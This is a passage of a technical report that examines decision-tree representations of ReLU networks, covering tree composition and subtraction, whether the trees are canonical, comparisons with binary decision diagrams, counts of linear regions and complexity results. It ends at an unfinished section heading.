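Schlüter and colleagues tried these operations on two networks they had trained on the continuous XOR problem. The task fixes the output only at the four corners of the unit square, so infinitely many functions besides |x − y| solve it. The trained networks were much larger than the two-unit network for |x − y|, because substantially smaller ones failed to learn the task. They had the same architecture but different training settings. The first came within 0.1 of the required value at every corner.

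The tree for the difference between the two networks was about twice the size of the original trees, far below the quadratic worst case. The differences were largest in the middle of the square, which is farthest from the corners where the task fixes the answer. With ε set to 0.3, the tree became much smaller. It showed eight regions where the networks differed by more than 0.3, all near the centre.

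The researchers then turned both networks into classifiers that return 1 if the output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They wrote a tree for this threshold by hand, with one test and two leaves, composed it with each network's tree and compared the results. The two classifiers agreed in the centre, where the networks' outputs differed most. Two outputs can be far apart but on the same side of the threshold, as 0.05 and 0.45 are. The classifiers disagreed mainly along the diagonal borders between the classes, where a small difference in output is enough to change the class.

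The two networks differ most in one place when compared by output and in another when compared by class alone, and the same pair of trees can be used to find both places. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that, with two inputs, a plot shows much the same thing. But the trees also rule out differences at inputs between the plotted points, and they extend to more than two inputs. The experiment illustrates the method on one pair of networks and provides no evidence about how well it works on larger ones.

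### Data flow and control flow

Schlüter describes the network as a representation of data flow and its tree as a representation of control flow. A data-flow representation shows how numbers pass from one calculation to the next. In a network, every unit computes a value for every input, and all the units in a layer can do so at the same time, which suits graphics cards. A control-flow representation shows which decisions lead to which result. In a tree, an input goes through a series of tests, and only the formula at the end of its path produces the output.

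For the input (1, 0), the |x − y| network computes both hidden units, 1 and 0, and adds them. The pruned tree tests whether x ≥ y and then evaluates x − y. Both return 1, but the tree also shows that the network would use the same formula for every other input with x ≥ y, which cannot be seen from the hidden values 1 and 0. Schlüter has good reason to consider control flow more suitable for formal analysis, because most methods of program analysis work with branches and the conditions for reaching them, which make up most of a tree.

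He also argues that the conversion removes the non-linear and distributed states of the hidden layers. The non-linearity does become easier to follow, since it now lies entirely in the branching.

The claim about distributed states is weaker, because the conversion removes the vector of hidden values but spreads each unit that produced it across the tree. Even the outer unit of ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2) became two tests before pruning. In a deeper network, one unit can turn into thousands of tests with different coefficients, one for each combination of earlier decisions. Someone who wants to know what that unit contributes has to find all of those tests.

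The tests also remain sub-symbolic, since a weighted sum of pixel values need not correspond to anything a person could name.

Schlüter and colleagues base their premise about interpretability on a 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which reports that the field recognises decision trees, rules and linear models as easy for people to understand. From this list, Schlüter and colleagues choose decision trees as "an optimal model" for piecewise-linear networks. A single linear model cannot represent a function with several pieces, but a set of rules could, with one rule per region, like the table for the two-unit network at the start. In a tree, regions share their tests, so a program can find the right formula without checking every rule. This makes the tree the more efficient of the two exact options. The survey's list names kinds of model but not their sizes, so it leaves open whether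 a very large tree is still interpretable.

### Composition does not single out the tree

The 2023 paper relies mainly on the premise about operations, but the ordinary notation for networks also supports these operations exactly. To compose two networks, one connects the outputs of the first to the inputs of the second. To subtract them, one places them side by side, gives both the same input and adds a final affine layer that computes the difference. The ε-similarity check is also a network, with two more ReLUs per output.

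Composing networks directly also gives a much smaller description than composing their trees. Two networks with 20 hidden units each compose into a network with 40. Their trees can have 2²⁰ leaves each, about a million, and the composed tree can have 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Pruning usually removes many of these leaves, but composition can still multiply the sizes of the trees, while it only adds the sizes of the networks.

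Schlüter's framework also includes a representation between the network and the tree: Afflang, a small programming language with affine steps and if-then-else branches. He shows that the translations from networks to Afflang and from Afflang to trees both preserve composition, addition and multiplication by a number. If preserving these operations were enough to make a representation natural, the network, the Afflang program and the tree would be equally natural.

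More generally, the property proves little because one can define composition on any exact representation by recovering the two functions, composing them and encoding the result. The operations on trees are more direct, since they work on tests and leaves without going back to the network. This makes the tree convenient to calculate with, which is probably the most that the agreement between constructions can show.

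*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that networks built from the gradients of ReLU networks, which are constant on each linear piece, represent the same class of functions as decision trees with affine tests. Because the branches share parameters, M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Lee and Jaakkola report that trees trained as networks predict molecular properties better than such trees trained by other methods. The network therefore seems to be the more natural description for learning a tree.

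Others have used logic to describe the network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* contrasts its approach with that of Schlüter and colleagues and argues that a network has an "internal logic" that one can compute with half-spaces, the sets of inputs on one side of an affine inequality. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Anyone arguing for the tree therefore has to name something it has that these alternatives lack, although their existence does not count against the tree.

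### What explicit domains add

A tree gives each formula together with the set of inputs to which it applies. A network determines the same sets, but finding them requires a search. For example, a network that computes the difference between two others returns that difference at any chosen input, but learning whether it is zero everywhere requires examining the network's activation patterns or running a verifier. Building the tree means doing this search once and storing the result.

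Many questions about the whole network then become a series of easy questions about single regions. For example, checking that the two-unit network from the beginning never exceeds 1 only requires checking its three rows. The formula 0 is always below 1, x is at most 1 for inputs up to 1, and 2 − x is below 1 for inputs above 1. Schlüter proves more generally that if an algorithm can decide a property on one convex region, running it on each leaf decides the property for the whole network. The total time is at most the time for one region multiplied by the number of leaves, and a tree with h levels of tests has at most 2ʰ leaves.

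Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers scale better than their trees. Building the whole tree to answer a single yes-or-no question is usually a waste, because a verifier can ignore every region that does not matter for that question. The tree becomes more attractive when someone has many questions about the same network or wants to know all the inputs for which something is true.

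One of Schlüter's examples is of the second kind. He generated 10,000 fictional loan decisions with a built-in bias: a 50-year-old man had an even chance of approval at an income of $52,000, but a woman of the same age needed $60,000. He trained 50 small networks on these data and converted each into one tree for men and one for women, with age and income as the remaining inputs. He replaced "approve" with 1 and "reject" with −1 and added the 50 trees for each sex. A leaf of 50 marks a region where all the networks approve the loan, and a leaf of −50 marks one where they all reject it. The two sums showed that every network had learned the bias and that the networks mostly agreed on where the boundary lay. Adding the networks' decisions directly would give the same total for any one applicant, but it would not identify the regions where each total applies.

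In a second example, Schlüter trained a network with 40 hidden units on 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Schlüter then built one tree with the recorded sex fixed as male and one with it fixed as female, and subtracted the second from the first. A leaf of 1 in the difference tree means that only the male version receives the favourable prediction, −1 means that only the female version does, and 0 means that sex makes no difference. The two trees had 81,803 and 10,789 nodes. Their difference could have had about 882 million nodes, but had 808,713 after pruning. The difference tree is exact only when each numeric feature is within one standard deviation of its mean, so it does not cover people with unusually high values, such as very long working hours.

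Part of what Schlüter found did not require a tree. For about 13% of the people in the test set, changing only the recorded sex changed the prediction, and running the network twice per person is enough to find this. The trees add information about people who are not in the data. For one person in the test set, he varied age and weekly working hours and kept the other features fixed. Within the box, the prediction depended on sex in 72% of that slice's area.

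## Is the description unique?

The first of the four tests of naturalness is whether a representation is canonical, meaning that it depends only on the function the network computes. In this section, "semantics" means that function, the network's denotation. A network's tree always has the right denotation, but two networks with the same denotation can have different trees. The function determines its linear regions and the affine formula on each, but not the order of the tests in the tree, how to cut a region into convex cells, or whether to merge two leaves with the same formula. The network and the construction determine those choices.

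### One region, two leaves

The earlier network with hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and output h₁ − h₂ always returns x, so it has one linear region. Symbolic execution tests x ≥ 0 and then −x ≥ 0, which gives four leaves:

| Units on | Inputs | Formula at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| first only | x > 0 | x |
| second only | x < 0 | x |
| both | x = 0 | 2x |
| neither | none | 0 |

Pruning removes the last two, because the region of one is a single point and no input reaches the other. The tree still tests x ≥ 0 and returns x either way. A network with one affine layer computes the same function, and its tree is a single leaf. Someone who sees only the larger tree might conclude that the network treats positive and negative numbers differently, which is true of its hidden units but not of its output.

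Merging the two leaves would repair this tree. Schlüter considers such cases very unlikely in trained networks as long as the leaves hold formulas rather than classes, since two subtrees will almost never compute exactly the same function. This is plausible when different activation patterns give different products of weights. But if every unit in some layer is off, the output no longer depends on earlier layers, and patterns that differ only in those earlier layers share one constant formula. Small changes to the weights do not remove this overlap. It should be common in networks with a very narrow layer and rare in wide ones.

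### An L-shaped region

The function max(0, min(x, y)) has three linear regions. It returns x where 0 < x < y, y where 0 < y < x, and 0 wherever at least one input is negative. This last region covers three of the plane's four quadrants and is shaped like an L. (Adding y to the six-unit example of Stargalla and colleagues gives max(0, min(y, y − x)), which is the same function in other coordinates.)

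Every leaf of a tree covers a convex cell, so a tree has to cut the L into at least two parts. A straight cut from the corner at the origin leaves two convex cells if neither spans more than 180 degrees. The L spans 270 degrees, so any direction into the quadrant where both inputs are negative will do, and there are infinitely many. The diagonal at least treats x and y alike, as the function does, but a trained network will rarely have a symmetry that could settle the choice. Three of the possible trees are:

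- Test x ≥ 0, then y ≥ 0, then x ≥ y. This cuts the L along the negative y-axis.
- Test y ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, then x ≥ y. This cuts it along the negative x-axis.
- Test x ≥ y first. If it holds, test y ≥ 0, and otherwise test x ≥ 0. This cuts it along the diagonal.

Each tree has three tests and four leaves, two of which hold the formula 0.

Actual networks can produce still other trees. Since x − max(0, x − y) is the smaller of x and y, a network can compute max(0, x − y), max(0, x) and max(0, −x) in its first hidden layer, subtract the first and third from the second, and apply one more ReLU. Its pruned tree has five leaves:

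| First test | Second test | Third test | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | x ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y |
| x ≥ y | x ≥ 0 | y < 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ y | x < 0 | – | 0 |
| x < y | x ≥ 0 | – | x |
| x < y | x < 0 | – | 0 |

Here the tree divides the L into three parts. Swapping x and y throughout the network does not change the function, but the second test is now on y instead of x, so the tree divides the L into three different parts. The two networks have the same size, architecture and denotation but different trees.

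### What the minimality theorem guarantees

Schlüter and colleagues prove that any of their decision structures can be simplified until it is "minimal in the sense that any further reduction would change its semantics". One kind of reduction merges two nodes that compute the same function on all inputs, and the other skips a test whose answer follows from earlier tests.

Once equal leaves are merged, neither reduction applies to any of the three four-leaf trees above. The same function therefore has three different fully reduced trees, so the theorem does not guarantee a unique result.

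A reduced tree is not necessarily the smallest one either. In the five-leaf tree, the test x ≥ 0 is unnecessary once x ≥ y holds, because an input with x ≥ y and x < 0 also has y < 0, so the test y ≥ 0 would send it to 0 anyway. The reductions leave the test x ≥ 0 in place because its answer does not follow from x ≥ y, and the subtrees with and without it are not equivalent. Equivalence requires the same output on all inputs, including those that never reach this branch. At (−1, 1), where x < y, the subtree with the test returns 0 and the one without it returns 1.

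Schlüter and colleagues later write that their structures give "a precise and minimal representation of the linear regions". This is correct only if "minimal" means that neither of these two kinds of reduction can still be applied.

### Six ways to count regions

Claims about the size of the tree also depend on what counts as a region. Stargalla and colleagues compare the definitions in 22 papers. The table gives the six kinds of region they found and the number of each in their six-unit network:

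| Kind of region | Definition | Depends on | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern | network | 7 |
| proper activation region | an activation region with an interior | network | 5 |
| convex region | a piece in a smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face | function | 4 |
| open connected region | a largest connected open set with one formula | function | 3 |
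| closed connected region | a largest connected closed set with an interior and one formula | function | 3 |
| affine region | a largest set with an interior and one formula, connected or not | function | 3 |

The numbers never increase from one row to the next, and they can decrease at every step. Another example has nine open connected regions, eight closed ones and seven affine ones.

Closed regions can overlap in a way that open regions cannot. On the negative y-axis, for example, x is 0, so the formula x gives the correct output of max(0, min(x, y)). The closed region for the formula x therefore includes this ray, which runs through the interior of the L. This difference between open and closed regions is easy to miss, and Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in the literature to it, including an algorithm that was meant to find closed regions but does not.

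The function determines the smallest number of convex regions needed to describe it, but not the regions themselves, because many divisions can reach that number. It does determine its open connected regions, which this report calls "linear regions". Stargalla and colleagues prove that these form the only smallest collection of regular open connected sets that covers the input space up to boundaries and has one formula per set. The "regular open" condition excludes sets with missing points or slits. Without it, the plane and the plane minus one point would be equally good descriptions of an affine function's only region. A list of linear regions with their formulas is therefore canonical, but the tree is not, because it stores each region as a union of convex cells.

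#### Is the tree linear in the number of regions?

In his thesis, Schlüter states that a network with r linear regions has a surrogate whose size is at most proportional to r. The 2023 paper makes a similar claim about "region complexity". It first describes region complexity as the smallest number of regions into which one can divide the input space and then, for trees, as the number of paths from the root to a leaf, which can differ from the smallest number of regions.

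If every leaf counts as a region, the claim is trivially true, because a binary tree with r leaves always has 2r − 1 nodes. It also holds for proper activation regions, because each corresponds to one leaf after pruning. It fails for linear regions, since h₁ − h₂ has one region but its pruned tree has two leaves. The gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, the sum of max(0, x − k) − max(0, k − x) over k = 1 to 10 is 10x − 55, which has one linear region, but the pruned tree has 11 leaves unless they are merged. The thesis notes elsewhere that one linear region can have arbitrarily many activation patterns and that paths correspond to patterns.

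Merging would reduce those 11 leaves to one, but it can't always produce one leaf per region. Schlüter points out that max(ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) and ReLU(max(x, y)) are equal, although the first has eight activation patterns, five of them feasible, and the second has only four. The function has three linear regions, all convex, but any tree for it needs at least four leaves. In a tree with three leaves, one leaf would be attached directly to the root and cover a half-plane, but none of the regions is a half-plane.

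### Decision diagrams that are unique

Circuit designers have used a canonical decision structure since the 1980s. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) represents functions from n bits to one bit as graphs now called ordered binary decision diagrams. Each inner node tests one bit, and every path tests the bits in the same order and ends in 0 or 1. A diagram is reduced if no test leads to the same node on both branches and no two of its parts are copies of each other.

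Bryant proves that, for a given order of the bits, every function has exactly one reduced diagram, and that any other diagram for the function has more nodes. The proof is by induction on the number of bits the function depends on. The root of a reduced diagram has to test the first of these bits, because both branches of a test on any earlier bit would lead to the same node. Setting the bit to 0 or to 1 leaves two functions that depend on fewer bits. By induction, each of these has only one reduced diagram, so the whole diagram is determined. A program can therefore check whether two functions are equal by comparing their reduced diagrams.

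The order is still a convention. For some functions, the size of the diagram depends heavily on the order, and finding the best one is a hard problem. The diagrams for integer multiplication grow exponentially under every order.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to networks whose inputs are bits and whose units output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of its units outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. A unit that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1 computes the same function. If C is 0, both units output 1 when at least one of A and B is 1, and if C is 1, they output 1 only when A and B are both 1. The two units therefore have the same reduced diagram for any given order of A, B and C, so the weights cannot be recovered from the diagram.

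For a unit with n inputs, the worst-case bound on the size of the diagram is proportional to 2^(n/2). If the weights and threshold are integers whose absolute values add up to W, the bound is proportional to nW. For 100 inputs with weights of 1 or −1 and a threshold of 0, nW is 10,000, while 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. This improvement allowed Shi and colleagues to handle networks with hundreds of inputs instead of dozens. For whole networks, they used sentential decision diagrams, which generalise binary decision diagrams and are more compact. They could then compute how many input bits have to flip before a decision changes, and found that two classifiers of handwritten digits were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness. *BDD4BNN* (2021) also uses binary decision diagrams, for quantitative analysis of networks with binary weights and activations.

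### Why affine trees lose this property

Schlüter and colleagues do not expect their own representation to have a canonical form, partly because affine inequalities can contradict one another, whereas bits are independent.

In the L-shaped example, the five-leaf tree and the tree with the diagonal cut both use the tests x ≥ y, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 in that order, and after merging equal leaves both are reduced in Bryant's sense. They differ only for an input with x ≥ y, x < 0 and y ≥ 0, where the first tree would return 0 and the second would return y. No such input exists, so both trees compute the same function. When each test reads a different input bit, every combination of answers belongs to some input, so the function determines the result for every combination.

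The second reason is that a fixed order can make an affine tree much larger. A fixed order helps in Bryant's diagrams because they have few things to test, perhaps 64 or 256 input bits. In an affine tree, one unit can contribute a different test on every branch, so five units can produce up to 31 tests. Applying all of them in a fixed order could lead to 2³¹ leaves, about two billion. Schlüter and colleagues therefore expect the size of ordered trees to grow doubly exponentially with the number of units.

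This estimate is too high because it includes infeasible paths. In the plane, 31 lines create at most 497 cells, so the tree needs at most 497 leaves. More inputs raise this limit, but never above 206,368, even for a network that takes whole images as input. Since the 31 tests come from five units, the coefficients of every test are a linear combination of at most five weight vectors, and the tests cannot create more cells than 31 hyperplanes in five dimensions. This limit is far below two billion but also far above 32, the most leaves that five units can give without a fixed order, so fixing the order of the tests may still make the tree much larger.

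A more basic difference is that a binary decision diagram tests the input bits, which are the same for every function and every network, while an affine tree's tests come from the network's weights. Another network with the same function may not contain those tests. Fixing the order of the tests would therefore not be enough to make the trees match.

### Cells that depend only on the function

Defenders of the tree could reply that one can take the tests from the function instead, because the boundaries between its linear regions do not depend on which network computes it. Extending each boundary to a full hyperplane (a line for two inputs, a plane for three) divides the input space into convex cells. The function is affine on each cell because no boundary passes through it.

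For max(0, min(x, y)), the boundaries are three rays from the origin. Extending them gives the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x = y, which divide the plane into six cells. Four of these make up the L-shaped region where the function is zero. To build a tree, we can scale the hyperplane equations using a fixed convention, sort them by their coefficients, and test them in that order, skipping any test whose result follows from earlier ones. Two networks that compute the same function then have identical trees.

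*Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024) uses a related construction, called hyperplane extension, to write a function as the difference of two convex ones. It extends only the boundaries where the function bends upwards. For max(0, min(x, y)) these are x = 0 and y = 0, and the result is

max(0, min(x, y)) = [max(0, x) + max(0, y)] − max(0, x, y).

The two lines alone would not be enough for a tree, because the function still bends along x = y inside one of the cells they form.

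*Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* instead cuts the input space along every hyperplane where two of the function's affine formulas are equal. Each cell then corresponds to one ranking of the formulas from smallest to largest, so k formulas give at most k! cells. The formulas 0, x and y give the same six cells as before. But the two-unit network at the start of the report has the formulas 0, x and 2 − x, and its function bends only at 0 and 1. This method also cuts at x = 2, where 0 and 2 − x are equal. So there is more than one way to make the cells canonical, and someone still has to choose between them.

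In a network with one hidden layer, extending the boundaries adds no regions. Each unit bends the function along a full hyperplane, unless other units on the same hyperplane cancel the bend, and Stargalla and colleagues show that the remaining hyperplanes divide the space into exactly the linear regions. Their check for cancellation is quick. Suppose several units share a hyperplane g(x) = 0 and contribute aᵢ · max(0, cᵢg(x)) to the output. The bend disappears exactly when the products aᵢcᵢ have the same sum over the units with positive cᵢ as over those with negative cᵢ. For h₁ − h₂ both sums are 1, so the description doesn't need the test at x = 0. For |x − y| the sums are 1 and −1, so the bend remains.

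With more hidden layers, boundaries can stop or turn, and extending them may create many more cells. For example, a function of two inputs that is zero except on ten separate pyramids with triangular bases has 31 linear regions, three for each pyramid and one for the flat ground around them. The ground can be cut into 21 convex cells, which brings the total to 51. Each pyramid also has six boundary lines, and extending all 60 across the plane gives almost 1,800 cells if lines from different pyramids are in general position. Almost all of the extra cuts run through flat ground. Extending the boundaries also requires finding them first, which means working out which activation regions belong together, and even counting linear regions is computationally hard.

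The other reply is that a representation need not be canonical to be useful. The fractions 1/2 and 2/4 look different, but people add and compare fractions without trouble. Schlüter and colleagues take this view of their trees. Every operation works on whichever tree one has, and subtracting two trees still decides whether the networks are equivalent. This defends the tree as a tool, but the subtraction can produce a tree with as many leaves as the product of the two original leaf counts, whereas Bryant only has to match two graphs.

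It is a weaker defence of the tree as the representation of a denotation. The number of leaves, the test at the root and the cuts through the L are properties of one tree. Before attributing them to the function, an analyst has to check that they would be the same for a different network that computes the same function, though this check is unnecessary for the linear regions and their formulas.

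## How large is the surrogate, and for which networks can it be built?

A tree needs at least one leaf for every linear region of the function, whatever tests it uses, so a function with a billion linear regions needs a tree with at least a billion leaves. "Semantics" here means the denotation, and what matters is how long an exact description of it has to be, compared with the network itself.

### The ceiling, and how the inputs lower it

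Each of N ReLU units is either on or off, so there are at most 2ᴺ activation patterns. Every linear region contains at least one activation region, so a network also has at most 2ᴺ linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives this as the basic upper limit. The limit is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of the ACAS Xu network.

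In a single hidden layer, the number of inputs can set a much lower limit. Each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, and m hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m hyperplanes. Montúfar and colleagues take this formula from work that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975.

One can derive it by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two, so the number of new regions equals the number of pieces. Counting the pieces is the same problem with one hyperplane and one dimension fewer. In the plane, a third line crosses the first two at two points, which divide it into three pieces. This raises the count from four regions to seven, so one of the eight patterns of three units is always missing.

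With four inputs and 16 units, the formula gives a maximum of 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 regions, while 16 units have 65,536 combinations of on and off. The network reaches the maximum of 2,517 exactly when the hyperplanes are in general position, which means that no two are parallel and no more than four meet at any point. Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy this condition.

When a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, the formula gives the full 2ᵐ, so it does not lower the count. In a first layer of 100 units that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns (about 10³⁰) normally occur somewhere in the input space, though not necessarily at pixel values that form a valid image.

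### Functions that need exponentially many pieces

With more layers, a network can have far more regions than one layer of the same number of units. Doubling the output of the two-unit network from the beginning gives

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. Now feed g into itself. While x goes from 0 to 1, g(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 2, and while x goes from 1 to 2 it covers the same interval backwards. The second copy of g therefore rises and falls twice. Each further copy doubles the number of segments, so ten copies, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 segments between 0 and 2. A single layer of 20 units with one input produces at most 21 regions. Merging equal leaves does not shorten the tree either, because each of the 1,024 segments has its own formula.

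Montúfar and colleagues describe such a layer as folding the input space. It sends several parts of the space to the same place, and later layers then treat those parts alike. They prove that a network with n inputs and L hidden layers of widths m₁, …, m_L, each at least n, can have at least

⌊m₁/n⌋ⁿ · … · ⌊m_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ · (1 + m_L + C(m_L, 2) + … + C(m_L, n))

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two inputs and three layers of ten units, this is 25 · 25 · 56 = 35,000. One layer of 30 units has at most 466. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, gives a one-input example in which L layers produce 4ᴸ regions.

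The 2014 theorem was meant to explain why depth is useful, since a deep network can compute a very complicated function with few parameters. It also implies that some small networks have too many linear regions for a short list. A small enough change to the weights of such a network cannot remove any of these regions, because each has some volume. Montúfar and colleagues conclude that random weights would produce that many regions with a probability above zero, "even though it may be very small".

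### Average counts are much lower

Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a typical network has, rather than how many it could have. Their theorem concerns a network with random weights, n inputs and N units, where N is at least n. In any sufficiently large cube of the input space, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ⁿ / n!,

where T is a constant that does not depend on the size of the cube. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. The theorem needs four assumptions:

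- The weights have a continuous distribution, so no exact combination of values has a positive probability.
- The same is true of the biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums) once the weights are fixed.
- The slope of each unit's value, as the input changes, is bounded on average, and so are the powers of that slope.
- The biases do not concentrate too tightly around any value.

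It also excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional networks do.

The average is low because a unit can add many regions only if it turns on and off many times as the input changes. Its value must swing steeply, or its bias must sit exactly where many small swings cross it. The folded function above swings steeply, with a slope of 2¹⁰ or −2¹⁰ on every segment between 0 and 2 after ten copies. Random weights rarely produce such a function, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that it is also hard to learn through training. Their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proves that in an untrained network, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

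For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick give the simpler estimate Nⁿ/n!, which they support with a heuristic argument and experiments. They trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images, where the estimate is N²/2. The count began near this value, dipped slightly during training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially over 20 epochs. For three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, while 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸. The counts also stayed near the estimate when the networks had to memorise random data, even though more regions would have been useful for that task. The evidence that counts stay near the estimate throughout training is experimental, since the theorem's constants could in principle grow during training.

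The slices that SyReNN computed are consistent with this. The ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so N²/2 is 45,000, and each of the eight slices had somewhat fewer pieces. All seven planes through the image classifiers also had fewer than N²/2 pieces, although these slices covered only bounded polygons.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, provide a more direct check, because they counted every region in the whole input space of small trained networks. Their algorithm starts in one region, uses linear programs to find which units' boundaries it touches, crosses each of these boundaries into a neighbouring region and repeats the process until it finds no new regions. They trained the networks to separate three clusters of random points. The table compares their average counts for four inputs and layers of 16 units with the estimate N⁴/24:

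| Hidden layers | Units | Patterns on paper | Estimate | Regions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65,536 | 2,731 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 43,691 | 42,243 |
| 3 | 48 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 221,184 | 223,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 699,051 | 624,000 |

The first count is exactly what Zaslavsky's formula gives. The others are close to the estimate and many orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

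For a fixed number of inputs, then, the number of regions in a typical network grows like a power of N instead of exponentially, but the exponent is the number of inputs. For the ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, the estimate is 300⁵/120, or about 20 billion regions. Each leaf would store 30 numbers (five outputs, each with five weights and a constant), for a total of about 600 billion, compared with about 13,000 weights and biases in the network itself. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and 1,000 units, the estimate gives no useful bound, because it is over 10⁴²¹ and the ceiling of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is only about 10³⁰¹.

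Merging leaves would not change these sizes much. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions.

### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi also prove that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2n neighbours on average in a network with n inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face. Every face lies between two regions, so the average is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. For example, three lines in the plane can form seven regions and nine edges, which gives an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, below the bound of 4. They prove the bound by removing one unit at a time and counting the faces and regions that disappear with it.

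This means that each entry of an exact surrogate can be shortened. In the network with 64 units and four inputs, each region is defined by 64 inequalities, one per unit. But a region has only 7.85 neighbours on average, so about eight inequalities are enough and the other 56 follow from them. For images, the limit of 2n is 1,568 inequalities, each with 784 coefficients. Regions that contain training data also tended to have more neighbours than other regions, a difference that matters to users and that the average does not show.

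They also prove that, in a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m units, one can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, even though the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice the distances are far smaller. For four layers of 16 units, the limit is 83,521 crossings, but Gaines and Bi estimated the greatest distance at about 76. A search that moves between neighbouring regions can therefore reach any part of such a network in a few dozen steps, but it still has to visit all 624,000 regions to list them.

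On realistic data, listing every region soon became infeasible. Gaines and Bi stopped after eight million regions for a network with 128 units that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs. The estimated total, 128⁸/8!, is about 1.8 trillion. They also had to stop at eight million for an image classifier, even though they analysed only its last two hidden layers of 64 units, which receive just ten numbers.

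### Counting regions can be hard even when there is only one

Stargalla and colleagues use standard classes of hard problems to prove that a function with few linear regions is hard to recognise. A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are.

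For networks with one hidden layer, checking whether there is more than one region is fast, but counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. Zaslavsky's formula gives the exact number only for hyperplanes in general position, so it does not cover the hard cases, where specially chosen weights make many hyperplanes pass through the same points.

With two or more hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one region under the four definitions that depend only on the function. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take "not x₁, and x₁ or x₂", which is true only when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. Writing 0 for false and 1 for true, the network computes

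max(0, T(x) + 1/3 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)).

Each of the last two terms is 1 at any corner of the unit square where the assignment violates that term's part of the formula, and 0 at the other corners. The function T, which ReLUs can also compute, is 0 at the four corners and negative everywhere else. The network returns 1/3 at (0, 1), and 0 at the other three corners and far from all four.

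The same construction works for every formula of this kind. If some assignment makes the formula true, the network has a small bump at the corresponding corner and therefore more than one linear region. If no assignment does, the network returns 0 everywhere and has exactly one region. Deciding whether the network has more than one linear region therefore means solving the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

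When the formula has no solution, the shortest exact surrogate is a single leaf that holds the number 0. Symbolic execution would take a very long time to reach it, because the function T bends at 0, 1/2 and 1 for each variable. With n variables there are therefore at least 4ⁿ activation regions, or about a trillion for 20 variables. So unless P = NP, a short description of the denotation can exist even when there is no quick way to find it.

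Even estimating the number of linear regions is hard. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compute an underestimate guaranteed to be within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 of the true number. With 20 inputs, this factor is about a million. They prove a weaker result for two hidden layers. Neither result covers activation regions, which correspond to the leaves of an unmerged tree, but exact counting is #P-hard for those too.

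The theorem also bears on the equivalence check from the algebra of trees, which subtracts one network's tree from the other's. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, but with two or more it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Although subtracting trees can take exponential time, no method can decide equivalence for these deeper networks in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

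Memory is less of an obstacle than time when counting activation regions. An algorithm can test each of the 2ᴺ patterns with linear programs, add one to a counter if the pattern occurs, and then discard the pattern. A tree, however, has to store every region.

All these theorems are about the worst case, and their proofs use weights chosen to encode a logical problem, so they don't show that trained networks are hard cases. Stargalla and colleagues cite the low region counts that Hanin and Rolnick reported as a reason to look for faster algorithms for trained networks.

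### Infeasible paths in 3,000 trained networks

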